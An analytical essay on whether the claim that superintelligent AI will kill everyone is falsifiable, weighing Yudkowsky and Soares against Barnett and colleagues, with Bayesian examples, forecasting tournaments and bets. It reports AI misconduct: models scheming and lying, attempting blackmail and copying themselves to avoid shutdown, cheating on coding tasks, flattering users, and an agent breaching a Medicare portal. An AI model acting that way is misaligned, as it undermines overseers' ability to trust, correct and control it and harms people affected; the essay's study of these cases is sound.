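Mossel complained that outsiders cannot refute many claims about what AI has achieved. Critics make the same complaint about the warning that AI will kill everyone, especially as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found. Critics who call the book's central thesis unfalsifiable mean that no observation could count against it. This charge is more serious than the one in a Lawfare review, which calls the thesis unproven, because nobody can expect proof about machines that don't exist yet.

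### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky and Soares argue largely through parables, but their case comes down to six premises:

1. Intelligence gives power over the world, and AI companies may build a *superintelligence*, a machine far better than people at planning and at getting what it wants.
2. Engineers grow such a system through training and do not design it part by part, and nobody understands its workings well enough to read its goals from them.
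3. Training leaves the system with drives that only roughly match what its makers intended, and the difference grows once the system has more power.
4. Hardly any of the goals that could result leave room for human beings.
5. In a conflict with humanity, a superintelligence would win.
6. Engineers can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but the methods must work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

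They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, and they want countries to agree to prevent it.

Current evidence bears on the first three premises. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make the first more plausible. The second would be false if researchers learned to read a model's goals reliably, and they can test the third by training a model to behave in one way and then putting it in unfamiliar situations. The other three concern systems that nobody has built, and no one could safely run an experiment on the fifth. But the argument needs all six premises, so if each has a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all six are true is only about 53%.

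### What the founders of Mechanize object to

The best-known version of the charge comes from *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written by the founders of Mechanize, an AI company. They write that their critics say their work will destroy the world.

These critics agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask for predictions about earlier systems, and call a theory that makes none "functionally unfalsifiable". In the book's chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they found a fictional dialogue between two aliens and a series of vignettes about an invented company, but almost no research on real models.

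They found something closer to evidence on the book's website. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of worrying behaviour:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed, lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware.
- In a scenario that Anthropic had constructed, most of the models tested chose to let a person die to protect themselves.
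- Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks.
- Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter its users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots fed people's delusions.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they would expect these six behaviours if AI systems had "alien drives" that usually coincide with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are human behaviours, since people cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person.

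Neither side had said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien and which as human. People have done so many things that a critic can find a human precedent for nearly any misdeed, and a believer can still call any oddity alien. S.K., who answered the essay point by point online, offers a stranger example, GPT-4o's preoccupation with spirals, which some of its users spread on Reddit. But the dispute over the word "alien" matters less than it seems, because a superintelligent person with selfish goals would be dangerous too, as a reader remarked when Barnett and colleagues' essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

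The essay also makes two complaints that are hard to combine. Barnett and colleagues call the theory untestable, but they say that the six cases support the opposite conclusion. If the behaviour of present models can count against the third premise, that premise is testable. They could consistently say that the evidence contradicts the premise and that its defenders refuse to admit it, but that would be a criticism of how the defenders behave rather than of the theory.

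Barnett and colleagues offer a further argument against the third premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and produced people who use birth control. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. *Gradient descent*, the usual method of training a model, adjusts every number in the network, so the resulting model should follow its training much more closely. They compare this to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where the child will very probably come to condemn it too.

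Another reader on the forum objected that developers adjust all those numbers by one simple rule, which gives them little fine control over a model's goals. Developers can indeed change every part of a system without knowing which changes will produce the goal they want. Both sides could predict how often a model trained to be honest in one setting will be honest in a very different one, and researchers could then test the predictions.

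### Were the theories fitted to events afterwards?

Barnett and colleagues also say that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them act friendly, and then maintained that their theory had fitted the new facts all along. If so, this was postdiction. But the essay quotes no earlier prediction of theirs that was contradicted by friendly chatbots. It leaves open whether the two men reinterpreted what they had said or had always been too vague to be wrong, and says the result is the same. The difference matters in judging the theory, because a failed prediction is evidence against it, while a vague one isn't evidence either way.

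Sabien, who endorses the book, says that events are confirming what MIRI has said for years about deception, hacking and unreliable substitute goals in systems as capable as today's. Some of this was common knowledge before MIRI existed. In a 1998 experiment cited in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Optimists and pessimists who knew of such results should both have expected language models to exploit badly designed rewards too, so the fact that they did is little evidence for either side over the other.

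Other critics object to the number of arguments for doom. SE Gyges, in *Against doom and pause AI*, recommends *On Those Undefeatable Arguments for AI Doom*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn. Gyges says it makes a good case that having many arguments is no merit in itself, and that people seem to believe in inevitable doom more because the idea is compelling than because of any one argument. The second point is psychologizing. The first is fair, but a long list of arguments can be legitimate. Suppose someone sees five independent routes to extinction, each with a 10% chance. The chance of at least one is then 41%. If a critic rules out one route, the figure should fall to 34%. A believer who stays at 41%, or finds a new route each time a critic rules one out, is protecting the conclusion from criticism.

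Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, rejected a similar complaint in a reply to *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*. He pointed to a report by Joseph Carlsmith that argues from explicit premises. All of them have to hold for the argument to work, so critics can attack any one of them.

Gyges thinks two developments should already have changed pessimists' minds. Training now takes so much computing power and electricity that a dangerous AI is unlikely to arise in somebody's basement, and language models grasp human values fairly easily. The first should reassure anyone whose fear depended on the basement scenario. The second is a weaker reason to change one's mind, because Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between knowing what people value and acting on it. They point out that chatbots can explain why it is harmful to encourage a delusion and then encourage one.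 Because the pessimists haven't changed their view, Gyges concludes that their "goalposts will always move", but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. To Gyges's credit, the essay names something that would worry its author more, such as much more energy-efficient AI.

### How much good behaviour should reassure us

Yudkowsky and Soares write that a model's friendly statements are "just not very much evidence" about what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it to make them. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but the second explanation is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

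The suspicion that a colleague's cookies are poisoned is implausible because very few people poison their colleagues, which we knew before we saw the cookies. The cookies are almost no evidence either way, since a poisoner would bring them too. With AI, the two sides disagree about what to believe before seeing the friendly behaviour. Barnett and colleagues are right that counting possible goals can't settle this, since most actual reasons for sharing cookies are innocent even if most conceivable ones are sinister.

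A numerical example shows how much good behaviour should count as evidence of honesty. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is deceptive, meaning that it hides goals its developers would reject. In one test, a deceptive model would behave well 95% of the time, because it has a reason to look harmless, and an honest model would do so 99% of the time.

| Result | Probability of the result | Chance that the model is deceptive afterwards |
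|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour | 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.99 = 97.8% | 0.285 / 0.978 ≈ 29% |
| Bad behaviour | 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 2.2% | 0.015 / 0.022 ≈ 68% |

Good behaviour lowers the estimate by about one percentage point, and bad behaviour raises it by 38. This asymmetry is legitimate, though it can look like prejudice against the model. The observer expected good behaviour almost regardless, so seeing it is only weak evidence. Because the small decrease is very likely and the large increase very unlikely, the probability-weighted average of the two new estimates is still the original 30%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

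An observer can't legitimately count good behaviour as further evidence of deception just because a deceptive model would also behave well. Suppose the observer's estimate that the model is deceptive rises to 35% after good behaviour and to 68% after bad. Weighted by the probability of each result, the average is nearly 36%, so scheduling the test is enough to make the observer more suspicious. Good behaviour can consistently count as evidence of deception only if honest models slip more often than deceptive ones, for example because deceptive models are more careful. In that case, each slip has to make the observer less suspicious.

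Small reassurances can also add up. After 20 independent tests with good behaviour, the 30% should have fallen to 16%, and after 100 to below 1%. This is the best reply to anyone who dismisses friendly behaviour altogether, and Barnett and colleagues rightly mention that millions of people use these systems every day. But those conversations are far from independent. If a model behaves well whenever it has nothing to gain from behaving badly, testers may learn little more from a million ordinary conversations than from the first few. They then need a different kind of test, such as putting the model in a situation that appears unmonitored or examining its internal workings.

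Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a different kind of test, which counts in their favour. They say that a model that truly wants to help and one with stranger drives would act alike in normal use, so people should look at unusual, high-pressure situations. Barnett and colleagues object that we have no reason to expect a superintelligence to face inputs chosen to trip it up. Even so, such situations can reveal a difference that doesn't show in normal use.

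But to treat these cases fairly, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to become less confident when models did well in them. They also warn that lessons from language models may not apply to superintelligence, because AI systems may redesign themselves or a breakthrough may replace today's systems. If that warning is right, the six worrying cases are no better a guide to superintelligence than the friendly conversations.

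Some cases also fit both views. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes the blackmail by Claude Opus 4 mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on preserving itself. Barnett and colleagues could say that the model was imitating human stories, and Yudkowsky and Soares could say that nobody at Anthropic had intended to teach it blackmail. Both would be right, so the incident does little to decide between them. Anthropic's explanation does predict that an otherwise similar model trained without such text would resort to blackmail less.

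The case is also weak evidence of how often models behave this way. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the exercise was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people". Researchers who look for a striking result and find one have shown that the behavior can happen, but to learn how often it does, they would need to test situations that weren't chosen for their effect.

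### Predicting the end without the path

In a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, the book responds to the demand for earlier predictions by arguing that we can know a superintelligence would kill us without knowing what will happen in the meantime. It compares this to knowing that you will almost certainly lose a lottery without knowing which numbers you will choose or which will come up, and to knowing that an ice cube in hot water will melt without being able to calculate where each molecule will go.

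Such forecasts can be sound. Nobody can predict when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but its chance of lasting an hour is less than one in a billion billion. Likewise, someone who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still be sure that it will beat a beginner.

In each example, though, people have good evidence about the outcome. Physicists have measured half-lives by observing vast numbers of atoms, and the chess program has won many games, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. The examples show that a person can be right about an outcome while knowing little about the path to it. They don't show that Yudkowsky and Soares are right about this one, so their confidence has to come from the six premises.

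A forecast of an end point also usually implies something about the path to it. A climate forecast for 2100 implies average temperatures for 2040 and 2070, though not the weather on a particular day. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next month. Similarly, if the third premise is true, unintended behaviour should keep appearing when capable models are used in unfamiliar situations, even after developers have trained against it.

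Yudkowsky and Soares come close to such a prediction when they write that no effort by AI companies has prevented *jailbreaking*, the use of specially written inputs to make a model break its rules. This claim can go out of date. Outside testers failed to find a general way around Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, which is weak evidence against the view that such weaknesses always remain. It is weak because the filter kept suspicious requests from reaching the model, so its success is not evidence about Fable 5's own drives.

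The authors are more cautious about the story in the second part of the book, in which an AI called Sable causes human extinction. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction". Critics therefore can't refute the book's argument by finding an implausible step in the story. The story, however vivid, also gives readers no evidence for it.

### Is the opposite view any easier to refute?

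In an online exchange about MIRI, one defender of its warnings argued that falsifiability is symmetric. If two theories predict the same things for now, neither can yet be refuted in favour of the other, so an optimist who calls the pessimist's view unfalsifiable must say the same of their own. The defender compared the dispute to one about a dog in a burning room. Someone who says that the fire will grow and kill the dog can refute someone who says it will go out. But if a third person agrees that the fire will grow and denies only that it will kill the dog, nothing that happens before the end will show whether the first or the third is right.

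Pessimists can fairly cite AI's recent successes against people who thought that machines would never do original mathematics. But those successes don't support Yudkowsky and Soares over Barnett and colleagues, who also expect very capable AI.

A critic in the exchange replied that falsifiability isn't symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would refute the claim that he never will, but another day without his return wouldn't refute the claim that he will return some day. The defender answered that each uneventful day is still slight evidence against a return.

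Both sides had a point, because they meant different things by "unfalsifiable". The defender was right in the sense that a likelihood ratio compares two theories, so an observation that can't favour one of them can't favour the other either. But Popper meant that a single theory is unfalsifiable if no observation could decisively refute it, which is true of a claim that something will happen one day, with no date given.

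MIRI's first blog post, in 2007, contains claims about what an AI can do. One reader drew several predictions from it, such as that an AI can be charismatic, and thought they had aged very well. But the reader added that an uncharismatic Claude in 2025 would not have refuted the claim that an AI *can* be charismatic. Pessimists deserve some credit for expecting such abilities when many people did not, but less than they would for a prediction that could have failed by a certain date.

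If nothing observed so far favours one view over the other, neither side can cite recent events as a reason for growing more certain. A pessimist who has become more confident since 2020 must have seen something that was more likely on the pessimistic view, and should be able to say what opposite observation would have been reassuring. The same applies to an optimist who has become less worried.

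### When waiting for evidence could be fatal

The sixth premise is the most practical answer to the demand for evidence. If decisive evidence comes only when a superintelligence turns on people, it will come too late to use, so anyone who refuses to act without it has in effect decided never to act.

This is a good argument about what to do, but it gives no reason to think extinction is more likely. Suppose a government puts the danger at 20% and expects that, if the danger is real, there is a 50% chance of a clear warning arriving in time. Waiting for the warning then carries a 10% risk of extinction. That may be far too high, even though the government never raised its estimate above 20%. S.K. similarly thinks that if a superintelligence had a 20% chance of committing genocide and an 80% chance of creating a utopia, nobody should build it until the risk was negligible.

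The argument therefore supports caution more than it supports near-certainty of doom. A critic who grants that AI might be dangerous hasn't granted that everyone will die. Using reasons for the first claim to defend the second would be a motte-and-bailey. Sabien denies that the book's defenders do this, and someone who openly holds both claims doesn't have to retreat from one to the other.

Barnett and colleagues dispute the premise. They expect no sharp line between AI too weak to resist control and AI that can kill everyone. They compare the stages in between to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. During those stages, they say, people will see problems and correct them, as they did with cars and aeroplanes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a parable about people who raise dragons as slaves. In the parable, the grown dragons will act together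 to roast their owners, whether they grew up quickly or slowly.

As Barnett and colleagues point out, nobody has raised a dragon, so the parable isn't evidence about whether slow growth helps. Their comparison with aeroplanes also has a gap. Engineers could learn from crashes because each one left most of humanity alive and aeroplanes can't conceal their faults. The main question is whether methods that correct a weaker system still work on a stronger one that could benefit from appearing to be corrected. Developers could gather evidence on this before any catastrophe by training a bad habit out of several models of increasing ability, then using disguised tests to check whether the habit had disappeared or the models had only learned when to hide it.

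### Three ways to dismiss any warning

People who dismiss the danger also have immunizing moves. The simplest is to say that there has been no catastrophe yet. This counts against anyone who predicted one by now. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that the danger begins with systems much more capable than today's, so they expected people to be alive in 2026, as the optimists did. Our survival so far is therefore little evidence against their view, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

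The second move is to say that a misbehaving model was only following instructions, which is sometimes true. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 4 misbehaved after instructions that invited the relevant kind of reasoning. In rare cases, the final version also tried blackmail or tried to steal a copy of itself when testers had told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals and had left it no ethical way to protect itself. These extreme actions were still more common than in earlier models. Anyone who blames the instructions should predict that the behaviour will stop without them, and testers can check that prediction.

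S.K. points out that the instruction alleged to have set off Grok's outburst told it only not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. If such an ordinary sentence can turn a chatbot into a self-declared Nazi, its developers did not have good control of it. The excuse that a model was "only following instructions" is reassuring only if the instructions called for what it did. If they didn't, people who use the excuse are describing, perhaps without noticing, the gap between intention and behaviour that the third premise predicts.

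Barnett and colleagues make the third move themselves when they argue that problems get patched. They say that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, observed what went wrong and fixed it. That is evidence that developers can correct many faults. But as a general answer to warnings, the argument can be made to fit any failure, because its defenders can count every fixed fault as evidence that patching works and say that any remaining fault will be patched later.

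To make the claim refutable, its defenders would have to say how soon a patch should work and how often the fault may return. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a user who reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet apologised when caught cheating, then cheated again where it was harder to notice. If later models cheat less even in hidden checks, that would support the optimists. If they cheat as much but people catch them less, a drop in complaints would be misleading. *OpenAI could help x-risk by wagering itself*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI make public claims about its ability to control AI whose failure it could not later deny. Such claims would hold the optimists to the standard that Barnett and colleagues want to apply to Yudkowsky and Soares.

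### Two readings of an agent's break-in

Korman considered an OpenAI agent's 2026 breach of an Australian Medicare portal a mundane security failure. Someone who accepts the third premise could see it as a case of a system pursuing its task past the limits its makers intended. Both readings can be true, because an agent can still do wrong by exploiting a portal with weak security.

Barnett and colleagues had written that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. The breach does not contradict this, since breaking into a portal is not such a plot, but it does make it harder to treat harmful behaviour as something that happens only in artificial tests. It also fits Barnett and colleagues' expectation of a middle stage, in which an AI can do real damage without being able to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares do not dispute that such systems can exist, but they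 argue that correcting them will not prepare anyone for a much stronger one.

Investigators could learn more from the agent's records than from either side's general theory. If the agent had no instruction to stay out and met no obvious barrier, Korman's reading depends little on the third premise. If it recognised that it had no permission, went in anyway and hid what it had done, weak security explains how it succeeded but not why it tried. Anyone who would call the breach mundane in both cases, or a sign of coming extinction in both, has not learned anything from it.

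## Ways to make both sides commit before the evidence arrives

When an AI model misbehaves, people who expect disaster and people who don't can both say the incident fits their view, because neither group said beforehand what they expected to see. Several procedures are meant to get people to commit to their predictions early.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate, proposed *adversarial collaboration* as an alternative to what he called "angry science", in which researchers attack each other's papers and reply in turn. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about what a study will show design and run it together, often with a neutral arbiter. Late in life, Kahneman used this method to re-examine one of his own findings. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that everyday happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year, but Matthew Killingsworth later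 found that it keeps rising. In 2023 Kahneman and Killingsworth published a joint analysis, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They found that happiness rose with income for most people but levelled off at about $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth.

Kahneman and Killingsworth could settle their dispute because Killingsworth had already collected the survey data they needed. Hyman and Honorton had no such data when they wrote their Joint Communiqué on telepathy, and people who disagree about human extinction have none either.

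### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make and judge predictions, tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that FRI recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were experts referred by the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. FRI chose the two groups because they disagreed strongly, so the groups don't represent experts or forecasters in general.

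For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that left the human population tiny or very poor for at least a million years.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
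| Catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Views barely converged, and argument doesn't explain all of the drop in the worried group's estimates. Of the six members who lowered theirs, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after GPT-4.

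After an earlier FRI tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that participants might not have absorbed the arguments about extinction because they discussed AI among a dozen other questions. The project tested this excuse by having participants spend eight weeks on AI alone. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, yet the gap between them remained. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the excuse.

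They also asked participants to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. To show how informative a good crux can be, they describe a worried person who starts at 25% and sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event. This person would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average is still 25%, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would reassure the worried group. But by participants' own estimates, the answer would close only about 1.2 points of a typical gap of 22.7. The other good cruxes each mattered mostly to one group, so evidence that persuades one group could leave the other unmoved. The worried group's cruxes were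 about alignment research, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully.

Much of the disagreement in the table seems to be about speed. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group reasoned from the extinction of large mammals after humans arrived. Each group also said it would learn a lot from seeing its own peers change their minds. That is reasonable if the peers are responding to new evidence, but a group whose members all wait for one another will be slow to respond.

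### Tournaments and panels

A tournament asks people to put probabilities on many questions and scores them when the answers arrive. FRI's tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, both experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Participants had underestimated AI, as the probabilities they gave to what actually happened show:

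| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad gold, which came in July 2025, had a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or nearly 4, in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but this exaggerates the evidence because the rapid improvement of language models affected all four.

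The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

Williams cites the 2.3% as evidence that AI enthusiasts have forecast better than their critics. It is fair evidence about capabilities, but it doesn't show who is right about extinction. FRI found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. So neither a worried expert citing the Olympiad result nor a superforecaster citing a good record on elections can claim authority on whether AI will kill everyone.

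In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) began LEAP, a three-year panel that questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves. FRI's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts from 277 experts. Their questions, asked in August and September 2025, included how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came a year later. Because the panel repeats questions, readers can also see who revises their views. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first repeat of a question from the first wave, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

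Badly worded questions can make a panel fail. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the panel had actually been asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 25% if they expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. FRI revised its report after the complaint.

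AI systems now also compete in forecasting tournaments. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. In mid-2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the systems match top humans on ordinary questions, but that it is not yet known how well they handle conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens. A crux is a conditional question, so a system that was good at such questions could give both sides an outside estimate of how much each possible answer to the crux should change their views.

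### How "AI 2027" has scored

Forecasters can also commit themselves to a whole story. In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible. Lifland, a co-author, said in the podcast interview AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that a detailed story is less likely to be true than a vague one but gives people specific hypotheses to test.

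In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% of the predicted pace. It had predicted that the best model would score 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The group judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace, but it was grading its own work, and some of the wording was open to interpretation. One reader complained that the group had never defined "frequently" in a prediction that companies would update their models frequently.

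In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the score to between 70% and 90%. Readers can't treat the rise from 65% as an acceleration, because the calculation no longer included some older predictions, such as the mid-2025 benchmarks. The update disclosed this change to the test. It also listed failed predictions. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario expected, and AI companies' security was weaker than the scenario had described. The largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI did seem more prominent, but they still counted the error.

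The authors have also moved their dates several times. Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened, went back and forth:

| When he gave it | Median date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | AI that can do virtually everything people can |
| Late 2025 | 2030 | The same |
| Early 2026 | 2029 | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human programmers |
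| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | The same |
| August 2026 | End of 2028 | AI that could replace a company's human researchers |
| November 2026 | 2027 | The same |

These revisions look evasive only if each new date replaces the old one without comment. The authors explained their changes, and the dates moved in both directions. A forecaster who always postpones, as Musk has done, could have predicted the next postponement and should have allowed for it in the earlier forecast.

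The November revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from that report that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They wrote that the model had been wrong and looked for the reasons, without reaching a firm conclusion. That was honest, but the figure that influenced them most was based on a report whose evidence Anthropic had partly redacted.

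Their new forecast also has a possible escape clause. They expect AI to be able to replace human researchers in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The condition is sensible, since a government could halt the work, but companies often delay projects for several reasons at once. To keep the forecast refutable, they would need to say now how long a pause, and at how many companies, would count as substantial.

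AI 2027 has two endings that follow from roughly the same premises, and AI kills nearly everyone in only one of them. Accurate predictions about the speed of AI progress don't show which ending is more likely. Someone who thinks AI will advance quickly and remain under human control would have made most of the same predictions for 2025 and 2026.

### What a bet commits people to

In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill took two days on X to agree on the terms of a bet, which three other people joined. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person has risen within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. At that rate the economy would double in five years. His side staked $60,000 against the other side's $240,000.

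The two sides closed several loopholes in advance. They measure from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. They include only human beings in the population, even if official statistics one day count AI systems. If the first estimate falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will use a later official estimate. But they put off choosing an arbiter, and nobody has put the money in escrow.

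The odds determine what we can learn from a bet. MacAskill's side expects to profit only if it thinks the chance of explosive growth is above 20%, and Moll's side only if it thinks it is lower. Suppose MacAskill's estimate is 30% and Moll's is 5%. Explosive growth would then favour MacAskill's view by 6 to 1, while ordinary growth would favour Moll's by less than 1.4 to 1, so MacAskill could lose the bet without having been badly wrong.

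The same reasoning applies to the bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Gary Marcus will give $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by then, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, will give $20,000 if it can't. A panel will judge. To expect to come out ahead, Brundage must be at least 91% confident, while Marcus only has to think the chance is below 91%, so the bet is a much harder test of Brundage's confidence than of Marcus's.

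| Event | Date | Confidence needed to bet on it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive US growth | End of 2033 | 20% | Open |
| AI does 8 of 10 listed tasks | End of 2027 | 91% | Open |
| AI market crash | End of 2026 | 17% | The side betting against it has claimed victory |
| End of the world | Start of 2030 | 50% | Open |

In the third bet, from *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the sceptic stood to win $25,000 or lose $5,000. In early 2026, after Anthropic's revenue had multiplied, the other party judged that the conditions for a crash could no longer be met and asked for payment.

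Nobody can collect on a bet after human extinction, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays first. Bet On It's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) reports that he gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, Colburn's side of the bet makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of the world ending by then at 50% or more. A person who puts it at 20% would be right to refuse, so refusal isn't a sign that the fear is insincere.

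A bet may also fail because the two sides never agree on it. The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a bet that the economy would remain normal until February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer's reason for using official statistics: fuzzy terms such as AGI "let people move the goalposts endlessly". DeBoer's limits were generous, since unemployment of 17% would count as normal. But he would lose if any limit was broken, including one that no official occupational category could lose half its jobs. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on everything else but thought some categories were small enough for this to happen even in a normal economy. DeBoer could therefore lose the bet because of job losses in one small occupation.

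Barnett and Besiroglu, who later accused Yudkowsky and Soares of making no testable predictions, had made one themselves by offering to bet at even odds that no more than one of several AI milestones would occur before 2026. In February 2025, traders on the Manifold prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8%.

### The joint statement

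The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month as "AI 2027". They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, listed 11 points on which the two sides agreed. Both thought that AI might soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, and that it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, that AI should not control critical systems, and that companies should be open about their safety measures. They could support the same precautions without settling who was right about the long term.

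Where the statement shows both sides predicting the same thing, events can't favor either view, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Both sides also expected that "strong AGI", AI able to do virtually everything people can, would probably not arrive before 2029, though the "AI 2027" authors agreed "only barely". By November 2026, those of them who wrote the latest update gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Unless Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their forecasts as much, the two sides now have the near-term disagreement they couldn't find in 2025.

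Both sides also predicted that in early 2029 AI systems would not be able to "independently discover new science", but they defined neither "independently" nor "science", so they could still dispute whether the prediction was right. An enthusiast can say that the mathematical proofs of 2026 have already refuted it. A sceptic can answer that mathematicians directed the agents, or that mathematics isn't science. Both sides did promise to work on measures that would distinguish the futures they expected, and Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself.

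### Preregistered tests and the ideological Turing test

An AI evaluator could copy the Transparent Psi Project. Before a model's release, the evaluator would publish the pass mark, a statement signed by a believer and a sceptic of what each possible result would show, and a hash of the test questions to prove later that nobody had changed them. For a restricted model, the developer would also have to give the evaluator access.

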